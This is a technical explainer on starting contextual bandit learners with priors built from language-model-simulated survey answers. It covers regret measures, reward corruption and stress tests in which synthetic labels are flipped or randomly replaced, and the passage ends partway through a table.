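# Robustness of bandit learners to misleading priors and corrupted feedback

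## Contextual bandits and the use of language models to start them

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, without knowing what each one pays on average. After each choice, it observes only the payoff of the arm it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe a gambler at a machine with several arms who can find out what an arm pays only by pulling it. In a contextual bandit, the learner also receives some information before each choice, called the context, and the best arm may change with it. For instance, a news site knows something about each visitor and has to pick one story to show. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, tested such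 a learner on records of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page and got 12.5% more clicks than with a standard bandit that ignored the visitor.

A bandit that begins with no information (a cold start) makes its first choices for real users more or less at random. Operators can shorten this phase with records from earlier campaigns, but such records cost money and raise privacy problems. In 2024 researchers proposed using a large language model to simulate many users instead, and training the bandit on the model's answers before the first real user arrives. The value of this warm start depends on how well the model's answers match those of the people it imitates.

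### A vaccine survey as a bandit problem

On 9 July 2020 Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, surveyed 1,971 US adults about vaccines that did not yet exist. They ran a conjoint survey, a method from market research that describes each product as a bundle of attributes, sets the attributes at random, and works out from people's choices how much each attribute matters. Every respondent faced five tasks with two hypothetical vaccines in each. The descriptions varied in seven ways:

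- efficacy (50%, 70% or 90%)
- length of protection (one year or five)
- risk of severe side effects (1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million)
- risk of mild side effects (1 in 10 or 1 in 30)
- emergency authorisation or full approval by the Food and Drug Administration
- country of origin (United States, United Kingdom or China)
- source of the recommendation (Trump, Biden, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or the World Health Organization)

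There were 576 possible vaccines. On average, raising a vaccine's efficacy from 50% to 90% increased the probability that a respondent would choose it by 16 percentage points, while changing its origin from American to Chinese lowered that probability by 13 points.

Suppose one task compares a Chinese vaccine that has 90% efficacy and protects for five years with an American one that has 70% efficacy and protects for one year. The respondent, a conservative woman of 62 who gets a flu shot every autumn, must choose between them. A bandit treats this as one round. The two vaccines are the arms, and the context is what the learner knows about the woman and the two descriptions. The learner recommends one vaccine and receives a reward of 1 if she chose it and 0 otherwise.

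Regret is the reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best available arm. Over a horizon of T live rounds it is

R(T) = E[ Σ (reward of the best arm in round t − reward of the chosen arm in round t) ],

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. If the better vaccine for this respondent would succeed with probability 0.7 and the learner recommends one that succeeds with probability 0.3, the round adds 0.4 to expected regret.

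To keep regret low over many rounds, the learner has to explore by trying arms that do not currently look best, in case its estimates are wrong. Russo and colleagues show what happens without exploration, using three arms that succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A greedy learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each arm and always plays the arm with the highest estimate. If it tries the worst arm first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that arm rises above 0.5 and later settles near 0.7. The estimates for the other two arms stay at 0.5, so the learner never tries them and never gets the data that would correct its mistake.

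In the vaccine survey, only two of the 576 arms are available in any round, because the survey recorded a choice between those two and the respondent's opinion of the other 574 is unknown. Researchers call a problem in which only some arms are available each round a sleeping bandit. A given vaccine may rarely appear more than once, so a separate estimate for each of the 576 would be useless. The learner has to work with attributes, so that an answer about one vaccine with five years of protection helps it predict answers about others with the same duration.

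### LinUCB

LinUCB, which Li and colleagues introduced for news articles, does this with a linear model. In each round, every arm has a feature vector x of d numbers, which combines facts about the user with facts about the arm. The model assumes that the expected reward is xᵀθ*, a weighted sum of those numbers with fixed but unknown weights θ*. LinUCB stores a d × d matrix A and a vector b of length d. Li and colleagues gave each arm its own A and b. The following version, from *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses one A and one b for all arms, which suits the vaccines.

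1. Before the first round, set A to the identity matrix I and b to zero.
2. Compute the current estimate of the weights, θ̂ = A⁻¹b.
3. Give every available arm the score θ̂ᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).
4. Choose the arm with the highest score and observe its reward r.
5. Replace A by A + xxᵀ and b by b + rx, and return to step 2.

The first part of the score is the predicted reward, and the second is an exploration bonus that is large when the learner has seen few feature vectors that resemble x. The learner may therefore choose an arm because its predicted reward is high or because it knows little about the arm. The constant α sets the weight of the bonus relative to the predicted reward. Li and colleagues derive α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2) for a confidence interval that holds with probability 1 − δ, which gives about 2.4 for a 95% interval. They warn that this choice of α may be too cautious in practice.

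A prior is what the learner assumes about rewards before its first live round, including how confident it is. LinUCB encodes the prior in the starting values of A and b. Li and colleagues note that the estimate has a Bayesian interpretation as a Gaussian distribution over possible weights, with mean θ̂ and covariance A⁻¹. A cold start, with A = I and b = 0, amounts to guessing zero for every weight with low confidence. A warm start replaces these values with a matrix A0 and a vector b0 from earlier data. The best guess under this prior is θ0 = A0⁻¹b0, and A0 sets the confidence in that guess along each combination of features. The larger A0 is along a given combination, the more live data it takes to move the estimate in that direction.

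In the simplest case, there is only one feature, and it always equals 1 for a certain arm. A is then one plus the number of times the learner has tried that arm, and b is the number of successes.

- Ten earlier trials with eight successes give A = 11, b = 8 and an estimate of 0.73.
- A hundred trials with eighty successes give A = 101, b = 80 and an estimate of 0.79.

The two estimates are nearly equal, but if every real user turns the arm down, the first falls below one half after six refusals and the second after sixty. The exploration bonus is 0.30α with the first estimate and 0.10α with the second, and a smaller bonus on this arm gives rival arms a better chance of being tried.

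Rewards go into b, while A, which determines the prior's confidence, depends only on the feature vectors. For a fixed set of questions, the prior therefore has the same confidence whether the answers are right or wrong.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for a problem about clinical trials, explores through random draws instead of an exploration bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible parameters of its environment, given what it has seen (the posterior). In each round, it draws one set of parameters from that distribution and pulls the arm that would be best if the draw were true (Bubeck and Liu, 2013, *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*). Russo and colleagues work through a case with three arms. The learner has tried two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five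 times, with two successes. Thompson sampling then picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never picks the second arm, which is clearly worse than the first after a thousand trials of each, but it keeps trying the third because its success rate is still very uncertain after five trials.

Thompson sampling takes the prior as an explicit input, and *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) uses the notation TS(p₁) for the algorithm run with prior p₁. For arms that either succeed or fail, the usual prior is a beta distribution whose two parameters act as imaginary counts of past successes and failures. Their ratio sets the initial estimate of the success rate, and their sum sets how confident the learner is in that estimate. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gives a linear contextual version, in which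 the learner draws its weights from a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance v²A⁻¹. A is the same matrix as in LinUCB (written B in that paper), and the constant v widens or narrows the draws. A prior in the form of A0 and b0 can therefore go into either algorithm unchanged. In both, an oversized A0 reduces exploration before any real user has answered, by narrowing the draws in Thompson sampling or shrinking the bonus in LinUCB.

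### Filling the prior with a language model

In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) proposed obtaining A0 and b0 from a language model. They called the method Contextual Bandits with LLM Initialization (CBLI).

For the vaccine survey, the researchers first sampled profiles of made-up people, using the characteristics that real respondents had reported, including age, state, income, religion, politics, experience of COVID and past flu vaccination. They then turned each profile into a short text.

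The language model then answers for each person. A prompt tells it to imagine the middle of the pandemic, pretend to be the person described, compare two vaccines, reason step by step and end by printing A or B, which becomes a synthetic label. Language models are sensitive to the order in which options appear, so the full method presents every pair in both orders and averages the results. With 576 vaccines, there were far too many pairs to do this, so the researchers drew random pairs instead.

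Alamdari and colleagues also asked the language model to score each option's appeal from 0 to 100, but the scores barely varied between options, whereas pairwise comparisons showed clear differences. Comparisons give a ranking but not true magnitudes. Suppose a user would accept arm i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other arms, and a coin toss decides the comparison when the user would accept both or neither. Then arm i beats arm j with probability ½(1 + pᵢ − pⱼ). Summed over all K arms, the expected number of wins is (K/2)pᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every arm, so arms with higher pᵢ have more expected wins. This proof assumes that the model represents the user faithfully, which is in doubt.

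The next step is pre-training, in which LinUCB runs on the synthetic users as if they were real, choosing an arm, receiving the simulated reward and updating A and b. One advantage of simulation is that the synthetic data cover whichever arm the bandit chooses, while records from an earlier campaign contain each person's response only to the one offer that person received.

Finally, the bandit runs on real users. It skips step 1, keeps A and b from pre-training, and repeats steps 2 to 5, adding the users' answers to the synthetic ones. The algorithm gives a synthetic label the same weight as a real answer to the same question. It no longer uses the language model, though other designs continue to consult the model's predictions during the live rounds.

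In the vaccine experiment, the vector x is formed by multiplying the respondent's characteristics by the difference between the recommended vaccine's attributes and the other's. Swapping the recommendation therefore turns x into −x, and the exploration bonus is the same for both vaccines. Under the published formula, LinUCB recommends whichever vaccine its current estimate favours, and α has no influence on the choice. Thompson sampling would behave differently with the same vectors, because a random draw of the weights sometimes favours the other vaccine. LinUCB therefore corrects a wrong prior in this experiment only as real answers accumulate in b, without any help from deliberate exploration.

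### The first results

Alamdari and colleagues tested CBLI twice, and both times compared total regret after 1,000 live rounds with that of a cold start.

The first test was a simulated email campaign for a charity, with no human donors and four arms, one each for formal, emotional, informative and personal writing. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 1,000 donor profiles and simulated the donors' responses during the live phase, while other models supplied the synthetic labels. The second test used the vaccine survey, with 10,000 synthetic users for pre-training and the actual respondents' recorded choices for the live phase.

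| Source of the synthetic labels | Charity emails (1,000 synthetic users) | Vaccine survey (10,000 synthetic users) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.3% less regret | 19.2% less regret |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| Mistral Small | 17.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 20.3% |

The 14 to 17% reduction in regret reported for the charity campaign excludes the GPT-4o row, where the same model supplied the prior and simulated the donors. That row is an upper bound, because it shows what a prior from the users themselves would have achieved. A cruder prior, which rated each email by how similar its text was to the donor's profile, cut regret by 6.4%, so the models' answers contributed something beyond text similarity. However, the charity result only measures how well one language model predicts another. The vaccine result is much stronger evidence because real people made the choices.

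On the vaccine survey, the first 1,000 synthetic users provided most of the benefit. They cut regret by 12 to 17%, depending on the model, and raising the number to 10,000 added three to seven percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the source, most of the benefit remained when the researchers withheld all personal and demographic information and left only the answers about COVID and vaccines. The reduction in regret fell from 19.2% to 14.8%.

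The warm start also helped most in the early rounds. With the same GPT-3.5 prior, it reduced cumulative regret by 19.2% after 1,000 rounds, 14.9% after 2,000 and 8.1% after all 9,855. These are percentages of a growing total, so the warm-started bandit need not have lost any of its early lead. But it stopped pulling ahead at the same pace, as one would expect once the cold-started bandit had also learned from real answers. The 9,855 rounds cover every task in the survey by Kreps and colleagues, and respondents refused both vaccines in 2,071 of them. Those rounds add nothing to either learner's regret as defined above, because neither recommendation earns a reward.

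These numbers come from particular models at a particular time, so a prior that helped once needs to be tested again after a model update. When Bayley and colleagues reran the vaccine experiment with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered in September and October 2025, 10,000 synthetic labels reduced regret by 11.5%. The two teams may not have measured over the same number of rounds, so this result is not cleanly comparable with the earlier 20%. But the later team also compared two snapshots of GPT-3.5 taken about nine months apart. With 1,000 labels, the older snapshot cut regret by 17.6% and the newer one by 7.2%.

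### Three ways for the information to be wrong

The warm start helped in both original experiments, but Alamdari and colleagues noted that, in theory, a mismatch between simulated and real preferences could make a warm-started bandit perform worse than a cold-started one. Whether this happens depends on which of three errors is present.

Random mistakes in the synthetic labels are unrelated to the person or the vaccine. The model prints B when it would usually answer A for that persona. These mistakes weaken the preference in the labels but do not reverse it as long as they stay in the minority, and the random variation they add averages out over many synthetic users. Bayley and colleagues later injected such errors deliberately to test how many a warm start could tolerate.

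Misalignment is a systematic difference between the preferences the model simulates and those of real users. Suppose the model gives far too much weight to a World Health Organization endorsement whenever it simulates a conservative respondent. The labels may be perfectly consistent with one another and still produce a wrong prior. Bayley and colleagues write this as θ_syn = θ_real + Δ, where θ_syn is the set of weights that fits the synthetic labels, θ_real is the set that fits the real users, and Δ is the gap between them. More synthetic data cannot close this gap and only increases A0, which makes the bandit more confident in the wrong weights.

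Live rewards can be corrupted after launch, as when a seller pays for automated clicks or a faulty page records purchases that nobody made. These false rewards enter b through the ordinary update, so they harm cold-started bandits as well as those with excellent priors. High confidence in A0 slows the correction of a misleading prior, but it also protects a good prior from false rewards. In the one-feature example above, the prior built on a hundred trials needed sixty refusals before its estimate fell below one half. If the arm is good and the refusals are fake, that delay protects the estimate.

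## How the loss from bad information is measured

Misleading priors and false rewards lead a bandit learner to worse choices, and researchers measure the damage as additional regret. They calculate regret in more than one way, so the effect in the same experiment can be small by one measure and large by another.

### Realised regret and pseudo-regret

In the earlier example, the better vaccine would succeed with probability 0.7. If the respondent always picks exactly one of the two, recommending the better one is still wrong three times in ten, because the learner cannot predict her choice with certainty.

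Realised regret compares each recommendation with the choice the respondent actually made, so it includes misses where the two differ. Pseudo-regret compares the recommendation with the best policy in expectation, so recommending the better vaccine adds no regret, whatever the respondent then does.

The vaccine experiments report realised regret. Alamdari and colleagues define regret in expectation but score their bandit against the participants' recorded choices. Similarly, Bayley and colleagues compare the learner with the arm that is best in expectation in their theory, but add 0 or 1 to regret in each round of their experiments. They also apply a known LinUCB bound to this experimental count. Under the bound, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but this holds only for pseudo-regret. If even the best policy chooses wrongly in a fixed share of rounds, realised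 regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, however good the learner is.

Expected realised regret equals pseudo-regret plus the best policy's expected misses. These misses are the same for every learner that faces the same rounds, so they cancel when one subtracts one learner's regret from another's. They do not cancel in a percentage. Take an invented test of 1,000 rounds:

| | Disagreements with respondents | Excess over the best policy |
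|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 300 | 0 |
| Cold start | 400 | 100 |
| Warm start | 360 | 60 |
| Reduction from the warm start | 10% | 40% |

The warm start gets 40 more recommendations right than the cold start in either column. A perfect prior would get 100 more right, which would reduce realised regret by only 25%. Realised regret can rise further than it can fall, since a bandit that always recommended the less likely vaccine would disagree with respondents 700 times, 75% more than the cold start.

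The share of unavoidable misses varies with the subject. If respondents were more predictable, and the three totals were 100, 200 and 160, the same 40 better recommendations would reduce realised regret by 20%. Bayley and colleagues also ran their experiment on surveys about immigration and holiday destinations. A smaller percentage reduction in those surveys could mean that the language model's prior was worse, or that people's choices were harder to predict.

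Experimenters use realised regret because a survey records one answer per person and question, which leaves the underlying probabilities unknown. To estimate how often the best policy would be wrong, they would have to fit a model to all the real answers and count its errors. A flexible model would partly memorise those answers and make the estimate too low, while a model that is too simple would make it too high.

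### Percentages and the horizon

The published percentages are reductions against a cold start:

100 × (cold-start regret − warm-start regret) / cold-start regret

A negative value means the warm start did worse. With the GPT-3.5 prior on the vaccine survey, Alamdari and colleagues measured a reduction that shrank as the number of live rounds grew.

Converting these percentages into numbers of better recommendations requires the cold start's total regret at each horizon. Suppose the cold start disagreed with respondents in 40% of the first 1,000 rounds, 35% of the next 1,000 and 32% of the rest.

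| Live rounds | Published reduction | Assumed cold-start regret | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.19% | 400 | 77 |
| 2,000 | 14.90% | 750 | 112 |
| 9,855 | 8.07% | 3,264 | 263 |

Under this assumption, the saving more than triples while the percentage falls by more than half. The warm start gains 77 recommendations in the first thousand rounds, 35 in the second thousand and about 19 per thousand after that.

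The saving grows only if the cold start's total regret grows fast enough to outweigh the falling percentage. Between 1,000 and 2,000 rounds, the total has to rise by a factor of more than 19.19/14.90, or 1.29. Between 1,000 and 9,855 rounds, the factor is 2.38. Realised regret should easily grow by more than this, because the unavoidable misses continue in every round and there are almost ten times as many rounds. Pseudo-regret might not grow enough. If the cold start's pseudo-regret only doubled from 100 to 200 between 1,000 and 9,855 rounds, then with the same percentages the warm start's saving would shrink from 19 to 16.

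A short horizon therefore makes a good prior look more valuable and can make a bad one look more harmful, because the live data have had less time to correct it. The right horizon depends on the use. A charity that sends 1,000 emails cares about the first figure, while a news site with millions of visitors cares much more about what happens later. Bayley and colleagues do not give a value for T in their text, so it is unclear whether their percentages reflect a short or a long horizon.

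### The tuning of the cold start

Percentages also depend on how well the cold start performs. If better settings reduced its disagreements in the invented test from 400 to 380, the same warm start would cut realised regret by 5% instead of 10%, and the excess over the best policy by 25% instead of 40%.

Both teams fixed LinUCB's exploration parameter α at 10, about four times the value that Li and colleagues' formula gives for a 95% interval. Bayley and colleagues report no search over other values. In the one-feature example, α = 10 gives an untried arm an exploration bonus of 10, although no reward can exceed 1. The bonus takes 99 trials to fall to 1, so a cold-started bandit would spend a long time choosing arms mainly because it knew little about them. Pre-training shortens this phase even if the synthetic labels contain no information about users. A smaller α would also shorten it,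 without any pre-training.

This objection applies to the charity emails of Alamdari and colleagues but not to their vaccine experiment, where α has no influence on the choice. In the email experiment, the prior based on text similarity serves as a partial control, because it had the same amount of pre-training and also reduced the bonus. It cut regret by less than half as much as the language models' priors did, so reduced exploration is unlikely to account for the whole gain. For the immigration survey, Bayley and colleagues describe concatenating the respondent's characteristics and the attribute differences. With such vectors, the two arms can have different bonuses, so α can influence the choice.

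A fairer comparison would tune each learner separately on data that the final test does not use. In *ParetoBandit*, Taberner-Miller (2026) set aside 1,785 prompts for tuning and 1,824 for testing a bandit that sends each prompt to one of several language models. The warm-started learners used α = 0.01, which is not directly comparable with 10 because the features have different scales. An α that suits a learner with a strong prior may be too small to make it try an arm it has no information about, so Taberner-Miller forced 20 trials of each newly added model. Giving the warm and the cold start the same α can therefore put either at a disadvantage.

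### What ten seeds can establish

Alamdari and colleagues averaged their results over ten shuffles of the survey responses. Bayley and colleagues averaged theirs over ten random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals. With 10,000 labels from GPT-4o, the reduction on the vaccine survey was 11.52% ± 0.75. If this is a standard t-interval, the average over many more such runs probably lies between 10.8 and 12.3%. Individual runs vary more than the average, so a 95% range for one further run is √11, or about 3.3, times as wide, from 9.0 to 14.0%. The wider range is more relevant to an operator's decision because an operator launches a campaign only once.

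Neither range includes the variation that would come from changing what stayed the same in all ten runs, such as the pool of respondents, the prompt wording and the language model version. Bayley and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed prompts may make the variation in the prior look too small. Their two snapshots of GPT-3.5 show how large the missing variation can be. With 1,000 labels, the confidence intervals for the two snapshots do not overlap, and reshuffling with only one snapshot would not have revealed the difference.

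On the immigration survey, 10,000 labels from GPT-4o reduced regret by 0.45% ± 1.58, so the prior may not have helped. That paper's main comparison contains 108 such results, from four models, three surveys, three levels of corruption and three amounts of synthetic data. Even if every interval is correctly calibrated, about five will miss the true average by chance.

Ten runs are also too few to rule out rare failures. If none of ten independent runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

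### Failures that averages conceal

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, criticize pseudo-regret because it is an average, which can look acceptable even when a few runs went very badly. They compare the learner with the single arm that would have earned most over the whole run. A learner that switches arms at the right moments can beat that arm and finish with negative regret, which offsets large losses in other runs. For example, if regret against the same arm is 500 in half of all runs and −400 in the other half, the pseudo-regret is only 50. They therefore prefer guarantees that hold with high probability, which limit the regret in all but a small fraction δ of runs.

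Experimenters can count catastrophic runs directly by choosing a threshold, such as twice the cold start's regret, and reporting how many runs exceed it. Taberner-Miller similarly counts the runs in which the bandit adopts a good and cheap new model, which happened in all 80 trials. Such a count depends on the threshold, since a run just below it counts as a success and one just above it counts the same as a complete failure. The count is also imprecise in small experiments. If the 80 trials were independent, a true failure rate of nearly 4% would still be compatible with seeing no failures.

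### The break-even rate

The break-even rate is the share of corrupted labels at which a warm start stops helping, and it summarises a series of stress tests in one number. In Bayley and colleagues' vaccine test with GPT-4o labels, it was between 40 and 50% of labels flipped. The rate does not show how much a prior lowers regret below that point or raises it above. One prior might lower regret by 2% when it is clean and raise it by 2% when it is badly corrupted, and another might lower it by 12% and raise it by 30%, yet both could break even at 45%.

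A break-even rate also applies to only one kind of error. With two options, random replacement picks the original label half the time, so replacing 40% of the labels changes only about 20% of them. The rate counts only the errors that the experimenters added. The language model has already made an unknown number of its own, so a break-even rate of 45% does not mean that a prior is safe whenever fewer than 45% of its labels are wrong. Finally, the rate changes with the horizon and the tuning of the cold start, because it is based on the same two regret totals as the percentages.

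### Normalised error

Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*, needed a measure that would work across many problems of unequal difficulty. They turned 524 classification datasets into bandit problems by letting the learner pick a label for each example and revealing only whether that pick was right. A wrong pick costs 1 and a right one costs 0. They also varied the number of warm-start examples and live rounds. For each combination, they computed

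normalised error = (e − e*) / (e_max − e*)

Here e is the learner's average cost, e_max is the average cost of the worst learner in the comparison, and e* is the error of a conventional classifier trained on all the correct labels. Subtracting e* removes an estimate of the unavoidable errors, which the vaccine survey percentages still include.

In the invented test, with the best policy as the reference, the cold start has a normalised error of 1 and the warm start 0.6. If the experimenters add a third learner that disagrees with respondents in half of all rounds, these scores fall to 0.5 and 0.3, although neither original learner has changed. The division also removes the absolute size of the differences, so a problem on which the learners differ by a tenth of a percentage point has the same weight as one on which they differ by thirty points.

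Zhang and colleagues plot the results as cumulative distributions. The height of a learner's curve at x is the share of problems on which its normalised error was at most x, so a curve that rises early means the learner did well on many problems. The plot does not show which problems these were, so two learners can have identical curves even if each fails on exactly the problems where the other succeeds.

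The paper's summary plot averages over ten conditions, one with clean warm-start labels and nine that combine three kinds of corruption with rates of 25, 50 and 100%. The paper's own method performs best in this plot, but a learner that ignored the warm start did better when there was little exploration and every warm-start label was shifted to a wrong class. The average gives each condition equal weight, although nobody knows how often each occurs in practice.

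The horizon also affects which learner does well. In a test that replaced a quarter of the warm-start labels with the most common class, a learner that used only the warm-start labels did well when there were about three live rounds per label, while a learner that used only live feedback did well when there were 184.

### True and corrupted rewards

When someone tampers with live feedback, there are two sets of rewards in which to count regret. Lykouris and colleagues assume that every arm first draws a true reward between 0 and 1, after which an adversary may alter it. The learner sees only the altered reward of the arm it chose. If s_t(a) is the true reward of arm a in round t and r_t(a) the altered one, the corruption budget C is an upper limit on the total alteration:

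Σ max over a of |r_t(a) − s_t(a)| ≤ C

Theorists use C to state how much corruption an algorithm can withstand. Such a bound covers the worst case and is a poor guide to typical losses. The operator usually does not know C. Because C is a sum, it is the same for 100 rewards altered by 1 as for 1,000 rewards altered by 0.1. It does not depend on when the alterations occur, although false rewards in the first rounds can do much more harm than later ones. It also includes alterations to the unseen rewards of arms the learner did not choose.

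Lykouris and colleagues count regret in the altered rewards. This is reasonable if users really experience the alteration. In one of their examples, construction next door makes a restaurant less pleasant, and a diner who goes there during that time does have a worse evening. But with click fraud, the altered rewards do not measure anything the operator wants. A bandit that showed the wrong advertisement because of fake clicks would have low regret by this measure, even though it did what the fraudster intended. Its regret should be counted in true rewards, meaning the responses of real customers.

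Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to machine translation. They treat professional translations as the truth and users' satisfaction as an imperfect substitute. After launch, the learner receives only users' reactions, but its regret depends on how well its output matches the professional translations.

Regret measured on the true rewards and regret measured on the corrupted rewards differ by at most 2C, where C is the total corruption over all rounds. Regret in each round is the reward of the comparison arm minus the reward of the chosen arm. The adversary can shift each of these rewards by at most that round's corruption, so it can change their difference by at most twice that amount, which sums to 2C over all rounds. This bound holds for every comparison arm, so it also holds for the best one.

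The two counts of regret can differ by the full 2C. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1 and arm B always gives 0, and an adversary swaps the two rewards for 100 rounds, so that C = 100. A learner that chooses B throughout those rounds has a regret against arm A of −100 in altered rewards and +100 in true rewards. Another 2C makes little difference to a guarantee that already allows for regret several times as large as C, but it can change the ranking of learners in an experiment. If 1% of 10,000 rewards are completely false, the two counts can differ by up to 200, which is more than the pseudo-regret of either learner in the invented test.

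Experimenters who corrupt the rewards themselves know both the true and the altered values, so they can report regret in true rewards. The operator of a deployed learner sees only the altered rewards and would have to estimate the true ones from a sample of verified outcomes, such as purchases that customers paid for and did not return.

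## Stress tests with random and flipped labels

Deliberately corrupting a known number of synthetic labels lets an experimenter measure how regret rises with that number. Bayley and colleagues ran this test on the warm start that Alamdari and colleagues had introduced, and extended it from one survey to three. Their main finding is that, on the vaccine survey and with three of the four language models they tried, a warm start still helps with 30% of its labels flipped, loses its advantage at about 40%, and does harm from about 50%. On the other two surveys, the benefit was small even with no labels altered, and some priors already raised regret.

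### The experiment

Besides the vaccine survey, Bayley and colleagues used one on immigration, which Jens Hainmueller and Daniel Hopkins published in 2015. It asked 1,714 American adults to make five choices, each between two hypothetical immigrants. Nine attributes described each immigrant, including education, profession, command of English and country of origin. The third survey, by David Miller and Serena Smith (2024), asked about 2,100 American adults to make ten choices, each among three holiday destinations in the United States. The descriptions covered the July temperature, travel time, attractions, the state's presidential vote, recent news coverage and community sentiment.

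The researchers gave the travel bandit two arms, like the others, by keeping the destination each person chose and drawing one of the two rejected ones at random. They report that using all three destinations changed the regret curves by less than three percentage points. That difference is small compared with the vaccine results, but most of the effects they measured on the travel survey are no larger.

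The synthetic labels came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and from the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. All four models are now old, so the percentages may not carry over to newer ones. Each model generated sets of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 labels. The researchers then corrupted a share p of each set in one of two ways. Preference flipping changes each selected label from A to B or from B to A. Random replacement overwrites each selected label with A or B at random, which may leave it unchanged. In the most detailed test, p ranged from 0 to 70% in steps of ten percentage points. The procedure was otherwise the same as with clean labels.

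### Flipped labels in the vaccine survey

The table gives the results for GPT-4o. Positive numbers are percentage reductions in realised regret against a cold start, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Labels flipped | 10,000 labels | 3,000 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +11.52 ± 0.75 | +10.91 ± 0.81 | +7.81 ± 1.31 |
| 10% | +10.41 ± 0.90 | +10.48 ± 1.19 | +6.50 ± 1.09 |
| 20% | +9.46 ± 0.92 | +8.43 ± 1.15 | +5.10 ± 1.50 |
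| 30% | +7.49 ± 0.93 | +6.60 ± 1.11 | +4.19 ± 1.71 |
| 40% | +2.98 ± 1.62 | +2.88 ± 2.01 | +2.18 ± 1.75 |
| 50% | −7.78 ± 4.04 | −4.98 ± 2.27 | −3.85 ± 2.02 |
| 60% | −21.52 ± 4.60 | −10.90 ± 2.70 | −4.77 ± 2.88 |
| 70% | −32.37 ± 2.30 | −19.53 ± 4.18 | −7.94 ± 3.55 |

Linear interpolation between the 40% and 50% rows puts the break-even flip rate at 43 or 44% in all three columns, so the number of labels hardly affects it. Above that rate, the learner can lose more when it has more labels. At 70% flips, the extra regret rises from 8% with 1,000 labels to 32% with 10,000.

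A learner much simpler than LinUCB shows why. Suppose it only has to find out whether people prefer a vaccine that protects for five years to an otherwise identical one that protects for one year. It adds 1 to a tally for every answer in favour of the longer protection, subtracts 1 for every answer against, and recommends the five-year vaccine if the tally is positive and the one-year vaccine if it is negative. Suppose also that 60% of both real people and the model's simulated people prefer the longer protection. Each clean label then adds 0.2 to the tally on average, and flipping labels at rate p multiplies that average by 1 − 2p.

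| Labels flipped | Expected tally after 1,000 labels | Expected tally after 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +200 | +2,000 |
| 30% | +80 | +800 |
| 40% | +40 | +400 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −80 | −800 |

When 70% of the synthetic labels are flipped, the learner starts out recommending the wrong vaccine. Each real answer raises the tally by 0.2 on average, so bringing it back to zero takes about 400 real answers after 1,000 synthetic labels and about 4,000 after 10,000.

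Flip rates below 50% make the labels less informative without reversing the expected tally. A flip rate of p shrinks the expected tally by the factor 1 − 2p but leaves the chance variation around it almost unchanged. When preferences are weak, N labels with flip rate p therefore separate the better option from the worse one about as well as N(1 − 2p)² clean labels. By this rough rule, 10,000 labels with 30% flips are equivalent to 1,600 clean ones. In the experiment, they gave a reduction of 7.5%, about the same as the 7.8% from 1,000 clean labels. At 40% flips, 10,000 labels are equivalent to only about 400 clean ones, but LinUCB still counts them as 10,000 answers, so chance errors in them take much longer to correct than errors in 400 clean labels would.

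The 50% row serves as a control. If the language model's answer matches the respondent's choice with probability q, flipping at rate p changes this probability to

½ + (q − ½)(1 − 2p).

At p = 50%, the result is ½ for every q, so the labels are coin tosses that reflect neither GPT-4o's accurate information about vaccines nor its misconceptions. The bandit trained on 10,000 of these labels had 7.8% more regret than one that began with none. Its prior held no information but was as confident as one built on good labels.

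Coin tosses rarely split evenly, and the imbalance grows with the number of tosses. In the tally, one side typically leads by about 32 after 1,000 tosses and by about 100 after 10,000. If the wrong side leads, it takes about 160 real answers to cancel the lead in the first case and 500 in the second. The measured losses at 50% flips also grow with the number of labels, from 3.9% to 5.0% and 7.8%. Where coin-toss labels do harm, a warm start must stop helping before the flip rate reaches 50%, however well the language model knows its subject.

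The labels in the 70% and 30% rows are equally informative, because reversing every label in a set with 70% flips would turn it into a set with 30% flips. With 10,000 labels, the set with 30% flips lowers regret by 7.5% relative to the cold start, while the set with 70% flips raises it by 32.4%. Part of this asymmetry comes from the measure, since realised regret has more room to rise than to fall.

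### Random replacement as a smaller dose of flipping

Bayley and colleagues randomly replace labels to represent uninformative answers and flip them to represent systematic bias. On the vaccine survey, random replacement never made the warm start consistently worse than a cold start, even when 70% of labels were replaced. They conclude that bandits are comparatively resilient to random errors.

With two arms, random replacement and flipping at the same rate differ only in how many labels they change. A random draw returns the original label half the time and the opposite label otherwise, so random replacement at rate p is the same as flipping at rate p/2. If an experimenter replaces 7,000 of 10,000 labels at random, about 3,500 of them change, and in 95% of draws the number is within about 80 of that.

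The flip results for GPT-4o can therefore predict what random replacement should do to a prior of 10,000 labels:

| Random replacement | Equivalent flip rate | Predicted change in regret |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10.4% less |
| 40% | 20% | 9.5% less |
| 60% | 30% | 7.5% less |
| 70% | 35% | about 5% less (interpolated) |
| 80% (untested) | 40% | 3.0% less |
| 100% (untested) | 50% | 7.8% more |

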